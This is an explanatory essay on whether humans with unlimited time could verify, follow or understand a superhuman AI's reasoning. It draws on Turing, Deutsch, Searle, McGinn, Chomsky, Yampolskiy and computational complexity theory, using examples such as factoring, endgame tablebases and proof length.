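# Whether Humans Can Comprehend the Reasoning of Superhuman AI Given Enough Time

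## What it means to comprehend an AI's reasoning given enough time

A superhuman AI outperforms the best people in at least one domain. Chess programs have been superhuman for decades, and in 2026 AI systems settled mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for generations. Anyone who wants to rely on such a system's answer has to judge it, despite being by definition less capable than the system in that domain. The difference may be only a matter of speed and effort, so that a patient enough person would eventually understand the system's reasoning. Or some of the reasoning may be beyond people however long they work at it.

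The question matters in practice because several proposals for making AI safe consist largely of gaining time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, wants developers to slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention "has time to keep up". In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wants many years of slowdown, because Lifland does not expect a confident solution within a year or two, even with AI systems speeding up the safety research. Extra time helps only if people can use it to reach sound judgements, including about work done by AI systems. If people cannot judge an AI's reasoning even with unlimited time, then slowing down or hiring more reviewers will not be enough.

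### Verifying, following and understanding

"Comprehend" can refer to three different achievements. Verifying a conclusion means establishing that it is correct, whether or not one knows why. Following an argument means seeing that every step is valid. Understanding an argument means grasping why its conclusion holds, well enough to explain the argument, shorten it or use it elsewhere.

A school contest problem shows how much these can differ. Pomerance (1996), in *A Tale of Two Sieves*, recalls a contest from around 1960 that gave students five minutes to factor 8,051 without calculators. Pomerance could have tried every divisor up to the square root, about 90, but suspected a trick, lost a couple of minutes looking for it, started dividing too late and missed the problem. The trick is to notice that 8,051 = 8,100 − 49 = 90² − 7². This difference of squares factors as (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or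 83 × 97.

Finding the factors took work, but checking them takes one multiplication. The pair 83 and 97 is what computer scientists call a certificate, evidence that makes a correct answer quick to check. The check works whatever method produced the factors, even if nobody has proved that the method is any good. But the certificate doesn't show which method was used. A student who tried the primes in order would reach 83 on the twenty-third attempt and hand in the same answer.

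Someone who understands the trick knows much more than the answer. Every odd composite number ab is a difference of two squares, because ab = (½(a + b))² − (½(a − b))², and the squares are easy to find when a and b are both close to the square root of ab. A person who sees this can factor 9,991 at a glance, because it is 100² − 3², and also knows when not to use the trick. It is slow for 2,041, which is 13 × 157. The squares are 85² and 72², so a search that starts at 46 has to try forty candidates to reach 85, whereas dividing by each prime in turn finds 13 on the sixth try.

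Following an argument falls between the two, and it is easy to mistake for understanding. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, gives two proofs that if two whole numbers are each a sum of two squares, so is their product. For example, 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and their product is 65 = 7² + 4². The first proof multiplies out (a² + b²)(c² + d²), adds and subtracts 2abcd, and regroups the terms as (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Anyone who knows school algebra can follow it, but most readers will still wonder where the 2abcd came from. The second proof uses complex numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. Each has a "norm", a² + b², so every sum of two squares is the norm of such a number. The norm of a product equals the product of the norms, so the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares. Both proofs establish the result with equal certainty,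 but only the second gives most readers the sense of having seen why it is true.

Avigad explains the difference by describing understanding as a set of abilities: to anticipate the steps, to find the proof or others like it oneself, and to recognise where else the idea applies. Poincaré (1905) made the same point earlier in *Intuition and Logic in Mathematics*, comparing a reader who only checks steps to a spectator who knows how the chess pieces move. The spectator can confirm that every move is legal, but understanding the game means knowing why the player chose one legal move over the others.

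People often verify things they can neither follow nor explain. Millions take metformin for diabetes, and trials and decades of use show that it works, but Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* notes that its mechanism is still not fully understood. A starker example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude, Anthropic's AI, found in November 2026. Computers have checked the proof in full, yet McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, would rather reserve the word "proof" for something people can share and learn from. That is a reasonable dispute about what mathematics is for, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether the hypothesis is true.

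An explanation can also convey why a claim is true without proving it. Poincaré describes how the geometer Felix Klein, wanting to know whether a certain kind of function always exists on a curved surface, imagined the surface made of metal and connected two of its points to a battery. The current must flow somehow, and its distribution defines the function. This picture conveys the reason well but does not prove that the function exists. Such pictures can also mislead. Poincaré remarks that earlier mathematicians would have called it evident that every continuous curve has a tangent, which is false. A judge who accepts an AI's answer because the explanation feels illuminating risks being misled in the same way.

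The strength of a pessimist's claim depends on which of these senses of comprehension the pessimist has in mind. Mind Matters (2020) gives a definition by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, under which an AI's decision is incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it. This standard is very demanding because it requires complete understanding and allows no simplification. Our understanding of metformin would probably fall short of it, even though no AI is involved. People could still be able to verify a decision in an afternoon even if it were incomprehensible in Yampolskiy's sense.

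### What unlimited time supplies

With more time, a reader can follow more steps of an argument, reread them, and spend years studying whatever the argument presupposes. The reader can also take notes instead of holding everything in memory. Notes matter more than they may seem to, because understanding doesn't require remembering every detail. Nobody who has understood a long novel can recite it, and someone who forgets a twenty-digit number can still work with it on paper. Time also allows people to build tools. For example, a person with endless patience who cannot beat a Go program could write a better one. Whether this counts as comprehension is debatable. The person may well be able to verify which move is best, but would understand the move no better unless the new program did something besides play.

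Other abilities do not grow with time, and working memory capacity is the best studied of them. Psychologists measure it in chunks, where a chunk is whatever a person has learned to treat as one item. *Expanded taxonomies of human memory* gives the classic estimate of seven chunks, plus or minus two, and the later revision to four, plus or minus one. Study lets people fit more into each chunk but does not increase the number of chunks they can hold. In an experiment by Chen and Cowan, described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who could not silently rehearse recalled about three chunks, whether each chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair.

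This becomes an obstacle when a problem can't be broken into parts. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) asked people to interpret graphs in which the effect of each variable depended on all the others, so they had to consider every variable together. Accuracy and speed dropped between three variables and four, and with five variables, people did no better than chance. If an AI's argument contained a step of that kind with fifty variables and no way to chunk them, it is not obvious how more time would help a person understand it.

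More time also does not supply missing data. Suppose an AI draws conclusions about Neptune's moons from a space probe's pictures. A reader without the pictures cannot reconstruct them by thinking, and a reader who has them may still doubt that they are genuine. Both readers need further observations, but not necessarily from a second probe. A telescope might confirm some of the conclusions at a fraction of the cost. Time also does not make the reasoning an AI displays accurate. If that reasoning differs from whatever produced the answer, a reader can understand every line of it and still not know how the AI reached the answer.

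### Whose time, and how much of it

"Enough time" has at least three readings, and people who disagree about the main question are sometimes just using different ones.

The most modest reading of "enough time" is one expert's career. That is much longer than the afternoon an actual reviewer may have, and it is enough to learn one or two new fields from scratch.

On a second reading, "given enough time" means that a community works on the reasoning over generations. This differs from one very long career because communities change the concepts that the next generation starts with. Avigad points out that number theorists credit the 1896 proof of the prime number theorem to Riemann's having defined the complex zeta function and worked out some of its properties decades earlier. Mathematicians also kept rewriting Dirichlet's 1837 proof about primes in arithmetic progressions, and Avigad and Rebecca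 Morris traced the versions up to 1927. A student who learns the later version benefits from ninety years of other people's work in a few weeks. The drawback is that "we understand it" may come to mean that different people understand different parts.

The last reading involves an ideal reader who never dies, tires or loses interest. Philosophers need such a reader to ask whether any limit is one of principle. Paul Humphreys drew the relevant distinction in writing about computer simulations, and San Pedro quotes his definitions in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*. A process is opaque to someone at a given time if the person does not then know everything relevant to knowledge of it. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing all of that impossible. Study can remove only the first kind of opacity, though San Pedro argues that both kinds come in degrees, so a person might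 reduce the opacity of a process without ever removing it.

Whether a simulation counts as opaque depends on how much time the reader has. Humphreys calls simulations essentially opaque to humans because no person or group could "in practice" reproduce so many steps so fast. No one could follow such a simulation within a career. An immortal with enough paper could follow any finite computation by working through it one operation at a time, though it remains open whether this would bring any understanding.

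The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. More time would let people follow the reasoning of the weak kind. If a system thinks a million times faster than a person, an hour of its thought amounts to about 114 years of ours, which is too long for one person's career but manageable for a community. Vinge illustrates the strong kind by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubts that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

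Vinge's dog example shows that more time does not automatically bring more ability. It does not establish that humans would face the same limit, since dogs have no writing or mathematics and cannot be taught any. Vinge also worries that an immortal mind of fixed capacity would, after a few thousand years, look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person". If the reader's mind has to grow to avoid that, whoever ends up comprehending the AI may no longer be human.

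### A bomb for the sixteenth century

Informal debate on the question tends to start from chess. One argument is that superhuman chess is still chess, so a reasonably good player can watch the games of AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, and follow its play even if the style is strange. On this view, if other domains resemble chess, greater intelligence will mostly produce moves that people can understand afterwards.

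The example in the reply is endgame tablebases, which are computed tables of perfect play for positions with few pieces. Some of the forced wins in them run to fifty moves, and nobody can explain why those moves win except by saying that every alternative has been tried. On this view, there may be nothing more to understand. The win is a brute fact about the whole tree of possibilities, like the value of the billionth digit of pi, and a far cleverer mind couldn't explain it either.

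Someone who thinks humans could comprehend a superhuman AI's reasoning can accept this and reply that endgame tablebases come from exhaustive search, which has little to do with intelligence. In domains with vastly more options, such as designing a virus, exhaustive search is hopeless even for an AI. It would have to rely on good heuristics and models, which one mind can sometimes teach another. Even the endgames may have an elegant theory that no program is yet good enough at teaching to put in a textbook. This reply seems right, but it leaves open whether humans could learn the AI's heuristics. A heuristic acquired from enormous experience may be neither a brute fact nor something that fits in a textbook, and we can't tell from the tablebase example how common such heuristics are.

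The most appealing argument for optimism is a historical analogy. A person from the sixteenth century, after guns but before Newton, could come to understand how a nuclear bomb works, given a willing teacher and textbooks that introduce each concept in turn. A day's visit to a reactor would not be enough. People can therefore learn to understand an invention that took them completely by surprise, and the same might be true of five hundred years of progress by an AI. But this ability would not help sixteenth-century Britain in a war against the present-day United States, because its people would not have time to learn.

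Schooling could overcome the objection that most people of that era could not read, and one could test this today by paying for an illiterate adult's education up to university level. The more serious objection is that the example assumes what it should prove. The physicists who designed the bomb had the same kind of mind as the sixteenth-century pupil, and they had already put their ideas into a form that such minds can use. An AI's cure for ageing might be a long list of interventions that work together in a way that no teachable concept explains. The example shows that human minds can overcome a very large gap in knowledge, but it leaves open whether they can overcome a gap in ability.

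### Bounded and open-ended domains

Part of the disagreement comes from treating chess as representative of other domains. Chess has fixed rules and a finite set of positions, and calculation can in principle settle every claim about it. In an open-ended domain such as biology, nobody has fixed in advance which facts matter, which concepts to use or what would count as a test. Asimov Press observes that AI scientists will have no intrinsic reason to keep to the categories that human researchers use.

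The boundary is easier to cross than it looks. Chess is bounded as the rule book defines it, but a game against a computer also depends on software. A system could win by triggering a memory error in that software, and no chess expert could evaluate that move. Mathematics is only partly bounded. Its rules of proof are fixed and a machine can apply them, but its statements are endless and mathematicians keep inventing new concepts. Applying mathematics to the world also raises the question of whether any real object fits the definition. Poincaré separated this question from the mathematical one and wrote that "experience alone" can teach us the answer.

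In an open-ended domain, a judge needs time partly to wait for outcomes. A reader might follow every step of an argument that a treatment for ageing is safe and still have to wait thirty years to see its thirty-year effects on people.

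## Whether the human mind has a limit that time cannot remove

A thirty-year wait would not stop a reader who never dies. Such a reader would fail only if the human mind could not grasp some ideas in any amount of time. The main argument that it can grasp every idea starts from a 1936 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing about people doing arithmetic by hand.

### From pencil and paper to universal explainers

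In 1936, a computer was a person who calculated by rote, and businesses and governments employed thousands of them, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997). Turing wanted to know the most that such a worker could calculate. *Turing and Post on Computability* (Epstein and Carnielli, 1989) reprints his analysis.

Turing describes a worker who writes symbols in the squares of a sheet of paper. There can be only finitely many different symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. For a similar reason, the worker has only finitely many distinct states of mind. The worker also takes in only a few squares at a glance, which is why nobody can see immediately whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number. Turing divides the work into steps so small that each changes at most one symbol or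 moves the worker's attention to a nearby square. The symbols in view and the worker's state of mind together determine the next step.

Turing adds that the worker may stop after any step, forget everything, and resume later if they have left a written note on how to continue. The note replaces the worker's state of mind, so someone with a small memory can still carry out a long calculation.

A Turing machine is an abstract device that follows a finite list of exact instructions. According to the Church–Turing thesis, such a machine can carry out any method that a person could follow by rote. An argument about AI depends on the converse, that a person can do whatever the machine does. The converse is easier to establish, because a person can follow the machine's instructions. Turing also described a universal machine, which can imitate any other Turing machine by reading a description of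 it, and a person who can read and follow instructions can do the same.

The physicist David Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, argues from universality that human brains can think anything an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can. With Turing's part filled in, the argument runs:

1. A superhuman AI is a program on a digital computer, so a Turing machine could carry out the same program.
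2. A person with pencil, paper and enough time can carry out any Turing machine's program.
3. Therefore a person could carry out every computation that the AI performs.
4. All thinking is a form of computation.
5. Therefore people can think anything the AI can think, and differ from it only in speed and memory.

Steps 1 to 3 are sound if the person has a copy of the program and its data, but they are impractical. If a program performs a trillion operations for each word of its answer, someone doing one operation a second would need about 32,000 years per word. An immortal could still do it. But a person can confirm that a neural network multiplied its numbers correctly without following an argument for its answer, and the answer could still be wrong.

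For step 4, Deutsch appeals to physics. In an essay that the Oxford Martin School (2012) published in abridged form, he holds that a computer with enough time and memory could emulate anything that physical objects do. The philosopher John Searle had argued that comparing minds with programs is only a metaphor, like earlier comparisons with steam engines and telegraphs. Deutsch replies that this universality is not a metaphor because it follows from the known laws of physics. Even if that is right, it shows that a computer could do whatever a brain does, not that a person could understand whatever a computer does.

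Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* goes further, claiming that "there can be only one type of person: universal explainers" (quoted in Fallible Pieces' *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*), meaning creatures able to understand whatever can be explained. According to The Deep Dish's *Book review the beginning of infinity*, a creature either can create explanations without limit or cannot create them at all, so anyone who claims a limit is appealing to the supernatural. Deutsch therefore rejects the astrophysicist Martin Rees's suggestion, quoted in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, that parts of reality may be beyond our brains just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch's claim covers only things that have an explanation, so if a fifty-move chess endgame is a brute fact, our failure to explain it does not count against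 him.

### Running every step and understanding nothing

The doubtful step in the numbered argument is the one from carrying out a computation to thinking the thought. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, gave the best-known example of someone doing the first without the second. An English speaker who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. The person does not know that one batch is a story, that another contains questions about it, or that the symbols they hand back are answers. Suppose that in the story a customer gets a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. Someone who reads Chinese, if asked whether the customer ate the hamburger, would infer that the answer is no. If the rules are good enough, the person in the room gives the same answer without knowing that the story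 has a hamburger in it.

Searle was arguing against the idea that a computer could understand a story merely by running the right program. The most common objection, which he calls the systems reply, is that the person is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the scratch paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Who is right doesn't matter for the present question. If someone worked through a superhuman AI's program by hand, the systems reply would imply that this created a second, very slow instance of the AI's understanding, but the person would still not share it.

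Searle answers the systems reply by having the person memorise the rules and do all the work mentally, so that no part of the system is outside the person. Some defenders of the reply respond that the person then contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Even if they are right, the English speaker could not tell anyone what a Chinese story was about.

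Adding people does not help either, because a group can evidently carry out a computation that none of its members understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a 1961 story by Anatoly Mickevich in which 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium and spend four hours doing small calculations and passing the results to their neighbours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian.

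Deutsch would probably agree about the room. He reserves "thinking" for processes that can create explanatory knowledge, and describes all existing programs as totally obedient, with no idea what they are doing or why. A person who merely obeys the rule book is in the same position. For Deutsch, understanding means guessing at explanations and discarding the guesses that fail. Even imitation can require this. Someone who learns to make fire by watching another person cut a groove in wood and gather dry kindling has to guess what each action is for. Apes, by contrast, can learn useful behaviours from each other without understanding their purpose, according to the Oxford Martin School essay.

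The person in Searle's room could study the rules instead of following them, looking for symbols that behave like names or like the word "not". It is unclear how much anyone could learn this way without seeing what the symbols refer to. But it would at least be an attempt to understand them, and unlimited time would help.

This answer is plausible, but Turing's analysis does not support it, because Turing was describing methods that demand no insight, and guessing an explanation takes insight. Deutsch therefore needs a separate reason to think that human guesses can reach every explanation. Drawing on the philosopher Karl Popper, he argues that all thinking beings must create knowledge in fundamentally the same way, by conjecture and criticism. But two people can search by the same method and find different things. Deutsch describes trying to understand something as searching a space of ideas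 far too large to search exhaustively, so much depends on which ideas a mind tends to try. An AI could spare us the search by stating the right idea, but we would still have to understand it.

A defender of Deutsch could reply that learning changes the brain. Someone who has learned to read no longer applies rules to letters one by one. If a brain could take on any program in this way, given enough teaching, it could also take on the AI's way of thinking, which would close the gap. But this claim needs evidence about brains, because nothing in the theory of computation shows that human learning is so flexible.

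### Cognitive closure and the comparison with animals

The opposing view is that the human mind is one kind of mind among many and has its own limits. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn calls a type of mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts do not allow it to understand the theory. A monkey, for example, presumably cannot form the concept of an electron. Electrons exist all the same, so a theory closed to us might still be true, and a different kind of mind might understand it easily.

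McGinn also imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, which is how David Hume thought human minds work. Such a mind might see iron rust and wonder why, but it could never find out, because it could not form the idea of an atom. With more time, it would only gather more perceptions. McGinn believes people are in this position when they ask how the brain produces consciousness. Introspection shows us our conscious states but not how they depend on the brain, and McGinn argues that studying the brain will not supply the missing concept either.

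McGinn admits that a long history of failure does not prove that a problem is beyond human minds. John Locke thought humans could never achieve a true science of matter, and McGinn accepts that Locke now seems to have been wrong. In Locke's day, someone who claimed that humans could never understand atoms could have cited centuries of failure as evidence.

McGinn borrows from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who divides open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. In *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, Chomsky (2014) regards the existence of mysteries as a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. The genes that enable us to grow arms and legs also prevent us from growing wings, and Chomsky expects our biology to enable some mental abilities and rule out others in the same way. Rats cannot learn to run a maze based on prime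 numbers, however much training they get, because they lack the concept. Mysteries also differ between species, since ants and bees navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments.

Chomsky also replies to Deutsch that the search for better explanations could be infinite and still have limits. English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them are Greek, and the infinite set of integers does not include all the real numbers. He is right about the logic, but his examples weaken Deutsch's view less than they seem to. Most of what can be said in Greek can also be said in English. Turing's universal machine has a fixed and simple design, yet it can compute anything that any other Turing machine can. There are real numbers it cannot compute, but an AI running on an ordinary computer cannot compute them either. So a mind with a definite structure, considered as a computer,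 need not be able to compute less than its rivals.

Part of the dispute is about how demanding the standard for understanding should be. Chomsky recalls that Galileo, Descartes and their contemporaries found a theory intelligible only if it described the world as a machine whose parts push on one another. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton himself considered absurd. Later physicists never made gravity intelligible in this mechanical sense. In Chomsky's account, they lowered their aim from making the world intelligible to finding intelligible theories about it. If understanding is a set of abilities, as Avigad holds, physicists understand Newton's theory very well. People might one day understand an AI's theory of physics equally well and still find the world it describes inconceivable.

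The comparison with animals looks weaker once language is considered. Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, a review of a book by McGinn, points out that an unaided brain probably could not grasp even long division. People manage it by shifting part of the work to pencil and paper, and language is the greatest aid of this kind. Chomsky's own work emphasises that people can handle an unlimited number of sentences. Dennett asks why, if we can understand them all, we could not understand the ones that state the solution to a supposed mystery. Dennett is also unimpressed by the monkey's ignorance of electrons, because the monkey does not understand the question either and so is not even baffled. Dennett challenges McGinn to find a creature that definitely understands a question but could never understand its answer.

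Language does make a rat's failure poor evidence about people, because people, unlike rats, can write down the definition of a prime number and work from it. But people can also read a sentence without understanding it, as often happens with an advanced textbook in an unfamiliar subject. Years of study usually fix that, but, as in the bomb example, the textbooks come from minds like ours. Dennett accepts that humans might never understand some phenomena. He objects mainly that McGinn reached this conclusion about consciousness without examining what cognitive science had to offer.

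McGinn's closest thing to a real example is children, who can often understand a problem before they can understand its solution. They usually catch up, but they are taught while their brains are still growing, and it is hard to tell which makes the difference. If brain growth is essential, an adult who cannot understand an AI's explanation will not have similar growth to help. Dennett's challenge describes the case that would worry us with AI, because people often ask the question themselves and then have to make sense of the answer.

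### Yampolskiy's arguments for incomprehensibility

McGinn and Chomsky argue that we should expect limits. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, tries to prove that they exist, at least for fully accurate explanations. Suppose a mortgage lender's AI weighs a hundred facts about each applicant. Naming the two most important facts behind a refusal would give an explanation that is easy to grasp but inaccurate, because the other ninety-eight also counted. Reporting all hundred facts and every weight in the AI's network would be accurate but useless. Yampolskiy argues that some decisions will always require a choice between an accurate explanation and one that people can understand.

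One argument treats explanation as compression, so a useful explanation must be simpler than the complete model but keep everything relevant to the decision. There are 2ᴺ strings of N binary digits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten all of them without giving two the same code. Some strings, and by analogy some decisions, therefore cannot be compressed without loss. The mathematics is correct, but incompressible strings look random, whereas an AI that predicts well has usually found some regularity. A justification also doesn't have to encode the model, as the factors of 8,051 showed. And if an explanation cannot be shortened, a reader with unlimited time can read the long version.

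Yampolskiy also argues that people can never fully understand some possible minds, because a human mind has finitely many possible states and those minds have far more. But understanding something does not require a separate mental state for each of its states. A child can understand how a row of 300 switches works, even though it has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible settings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

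Some of the arguments rest on theorems that restrict AI systems as much as people. Charlesworth's Comprehensibility Theorem implies that no agent, natural or artificial, can fully comprehend itself in a certain strict, deductive sense. Yampolskiy infers that such an agent could not explain itself. Perhaps it could not do so completely, but mathematicians explain their proofs without knowing how their own brains work. Yampolskiy also cites Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, under which some true statements are unprovable in any consistent formal system that is capable of basic arithmetic and has axioms a machine could list. If decisions correspond to conjectures and explanations to proofs, some decisions have no explanation. But where no proof exists, the AI does not have one either, so there would be no reasoning for people to miss.

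Yampolskiy argues that each subject demands a certain level of ability. He notes that prospective graduate students in the mathematical sciences average 163 on the quantitative part of a standard admissions test, against 148 for those choosing history. By the same reasoning, a concept that required an IQ above 250 would be beyond everyone, since nobody has ever scored so high. We would be like small children who ask where babies come from and are told about a stork. But the test scores measure how applicants perform in a few hours, which is weak evidence of what a historian could learn in two hundred years. IQ scores also rank people against one another, so "an IQ of 250" does not correspond to a known level of difficulty. The comparison with children may still be right, but Yampolskiy assumes it.

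Yampolskiy adds that some proofs are too long for anyone to survey, but this is an obstacle only for readers with limited time or stamina. The remaining argument comes from the theory of automata, which are idealised machines that differ in the patterns they can recognise. A machine with a fixed amount of memory cannot check whether brackets balance when they may be nested to any depth. A machine with an unlimited stack, a memory in which only the latest entry is accessible, can do this but fails on other patterns. Yampolskiy suggests that the gap between people and a superintelligence is like the gap between the weaker and stronger machines.

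Turing's worker with unlimited paper, however, is already as powerful as a Turing machine, which is at the top of this hierarchy. Yampolskiy in effect concedes this when he puts people and superintelligent machines in the same class "theoretically, given infinite time". He argues that people will still fail "in practice", because a machine that holds a trillion items in short-term memory might as well have an infinite memory compared with someone who holds seven. That may well be right for a reviewer whose time is limited to one career, but it is not evidence of a limit that unlimited time could not remove.

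### Speed and quality

Two terms from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* help describe the remaining disagreement. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster, according to Pablo's summary in *Speed superintelligence*. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent", according to Pablo and Leo's summary in *Quality superintelligence*. Vinge drew a similar distinction between weak and strong superhumanity.

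On either view, people with unlimited time could catch up with a speed superintelligence. The two sides disagree about whether higher-quality intelligence can be more than greater speed, memory and knowledge. Deutsch thinks it cannot, and rejects the worry that people might be to AGIs as insects are to people. If Chomsky and McGinn are right about human minds, higher-quality intelligence might include concepts that we cannot form. Someone could then run the AI's program perfectly for a million years and understand no more of its reasoning than the person in Searle's room understands of Chinese.

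Deutsch's position is easier to defend if the reader is allowed to change. Deutsch expects technology to make up any difference in speed and memory. Fourmilab's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* suggests that the tools people could use to explain everything may eventually include "our own intellectually transcendent descendents". But such descendants, like an immortal whose mind has had to grow, might no longer be human.

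Observation may never settle whether the human mind has such a limit. Suppose that people studied an AI's theory for a thousand years, with the AI as a patient teacher, and still could not apply it to a new case. Chomsky could call the theory a mystery for humans, and Deutsch could reply that nobody had yet found the right explanation. If people later succeeded, that would show only that humans could understand this particular theory.

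## How length, memory and error limit a patient reader

Even if Deutsch is right that no idea is closed to the human mind, a patient reader could still fail because an argument is too long to finish, one of its steps involves too many things at once, or the reader overlooks a mistake. The first obstacle, length, has a well-developed mathematical theory called computational complexity, which describes how the work needed to answer a question grows with its size.

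### Questions with short certificates

In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines a Meta employee who must find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, and three billion users form more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ such groups. But anyone given a list of 300 names can check it by looking up all 44,850 pairs, which takes about 125 hours at ten seconds a pair.

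NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate, like this list, that is quick to check. "Quick" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. P is the class of questions that a computer can answer quickly without a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP problem is whether the two classes are the same. It was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believes they differ but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. If they do differ, people can check some answers that they could never have found, which would help anyone who has to judge a superhuman AI.

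A "no" is harder to certify, because an AI that reports that no 300 users are all friends with each other has no list to show. Sometimes it can prove the claim by sorting all the users into 299 teams so that no two friends are in the same team. Any 300 users must then include two from the same team, who are not friends. But some networks have neither a group of 300 mutual friends nor such a sorting, and nobody knows a type of short certificate that covers every case.

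A puzzle about sequences of +1s and −1s shows how large the difference can be. The aim is to find a sequence in which, for any whole number d, adding up every dth term from the start and stopping anywhere gives a total between −2 and 2. In 2014 a computer search found one with 1,160 terms, and a person can check it with a little over 8,000 small additions. With 1,161 terms the task is impossible, and the original proof of this took up 13 gigabytes. Someone reading one character a second without sleeping would need about 412 years to read it. A later version of 850 megabytes would take 27 years, so one very dedicated person could read it, while the original would have needed a group of readers.

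### Games on very large boards

PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes many questions about games, such as whether the first player can force a win in Hex. The two Hex players take turns claiming cells, and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. A patient reader can find out whether the first player can force a win by trying one line of play at a time and erasing it before starting the next. This takes little paper but an enormous amount of time.

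A certificate for the win would have to include a reply to everything the opponent might do. If the opponent has only two sensible choices on each of 50 turns, there are more than 10¹⁵ lines of play. Researchers therefore do not expect such wins to have short certificates in general. But a reader who can question the prover may do better, through interactive proofs.

EXPTIME, a larger class still, contains the questions that a computer can answer in exponential time, which means that a slightly larger question can take twice as much work. Generalised chess is played on a board of any size, with correspondingly more pieces. In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that deciding who wins from a given position is EXPTIME-complete, so a quick method for it would give a quick method for every question in EXPTIME. Some of those questions provably have no quick method, so generalised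 chess has none either.

Nobody has proved that some wins in generalised chess lack short certificates, but if every win had one, every problem in EXPTIME would be in NP, which complexity theorists doubt. A game on a large board can last for an exponential number of moves, so even a single line of play may be too long to write down.

These results have limited bearing on real chess programs, because complexity classes describe how the work grows as the board grows, and a real board always has 64 squares. The classes also describe the hardest positions, while many ordinary positions have short certificates, such as a checkmate in two moves to which the opponent has only three possible replies. Fortnow similarly argues that even if P and NP differ, existing programs may work well on the problems people care about.

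The proved limits apply to AI as much as to people. In November 2026, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of a close relative of P ≠ NP, which Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. The proof concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a larger table, both add up one product for every way of choosing one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives some of the products a minus sign. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such products, but the determinant has a shortcut that avoids writing them all out. According to the new proof, any general recipe for the permanent that uses only additions and multiplications must grow faster than any fixed power of the number of rows, so there is no short recipe of that kind for an AI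 to find.

Generalised chess is similar. On a large enough board, neither a human nor an AI could work out the winner of every position. A superhuman program would often be estimating who was ahead, and in those positions it would have no complete argument to show a reader.

### Proofs that shrink and facts that do not

A proof is sometimes long only because nobody has found the right concepts yet. In 1905 Emanuel Lasker took 98 pages to prove a theorem in algebra that now takes less than a page. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 proof of another theorem took 216 pages, and current versions take 10 or 20.

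Kurt Gödel showed in 1936 that a stronger set of assumptions can shorten some proofs far more than this. His speed-up theorem is easiest to see with a sentence that refers to itself: "This statement cannot be proved in Peano arithmetic in fewer than a googolplex symbols." Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. The argument goes as follows:

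1. Suppose the sentence had a proof with fewer than a googolplex symbols. The sentence would then be false.
2. Peano arithmetic could show that it was false, by writing out the short proof and checking it. Peano arithmetic would then prove both the sentence and its opposite.
3. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, no such short proof exists and the sentence is true.
4. Peano arithmetic can still prove the sentence by going through every shorter string of symbols and confirming that none of them is a proof. But this takes at least a googolplex symbols, and the observable universe does not contain enough matter to write them down.

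If we add an axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent, steps 1 to 3 become a short proof in the stronger system. Harvey Friedman found the same effect in statements that do not refer to themselves. One is that in any long enough sequence of branching diagrams, where the kth diagram has at most k + 10 points, some diagram fits inside a later one. The number of symbols in its shortest proof in Peano arithmetic is at least the value of a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below. The statement has a short proof in a system that also has axioms about sets of numbers.

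An AI might therefore offer a choice between a proof that is too long to read and a short one that relies on an unfamiliar axiom. To trust the short proof, a reader would need some independent reason to accept the axiom, because an axiom that contradicts the others makes every statement easy to prove, including false ones.

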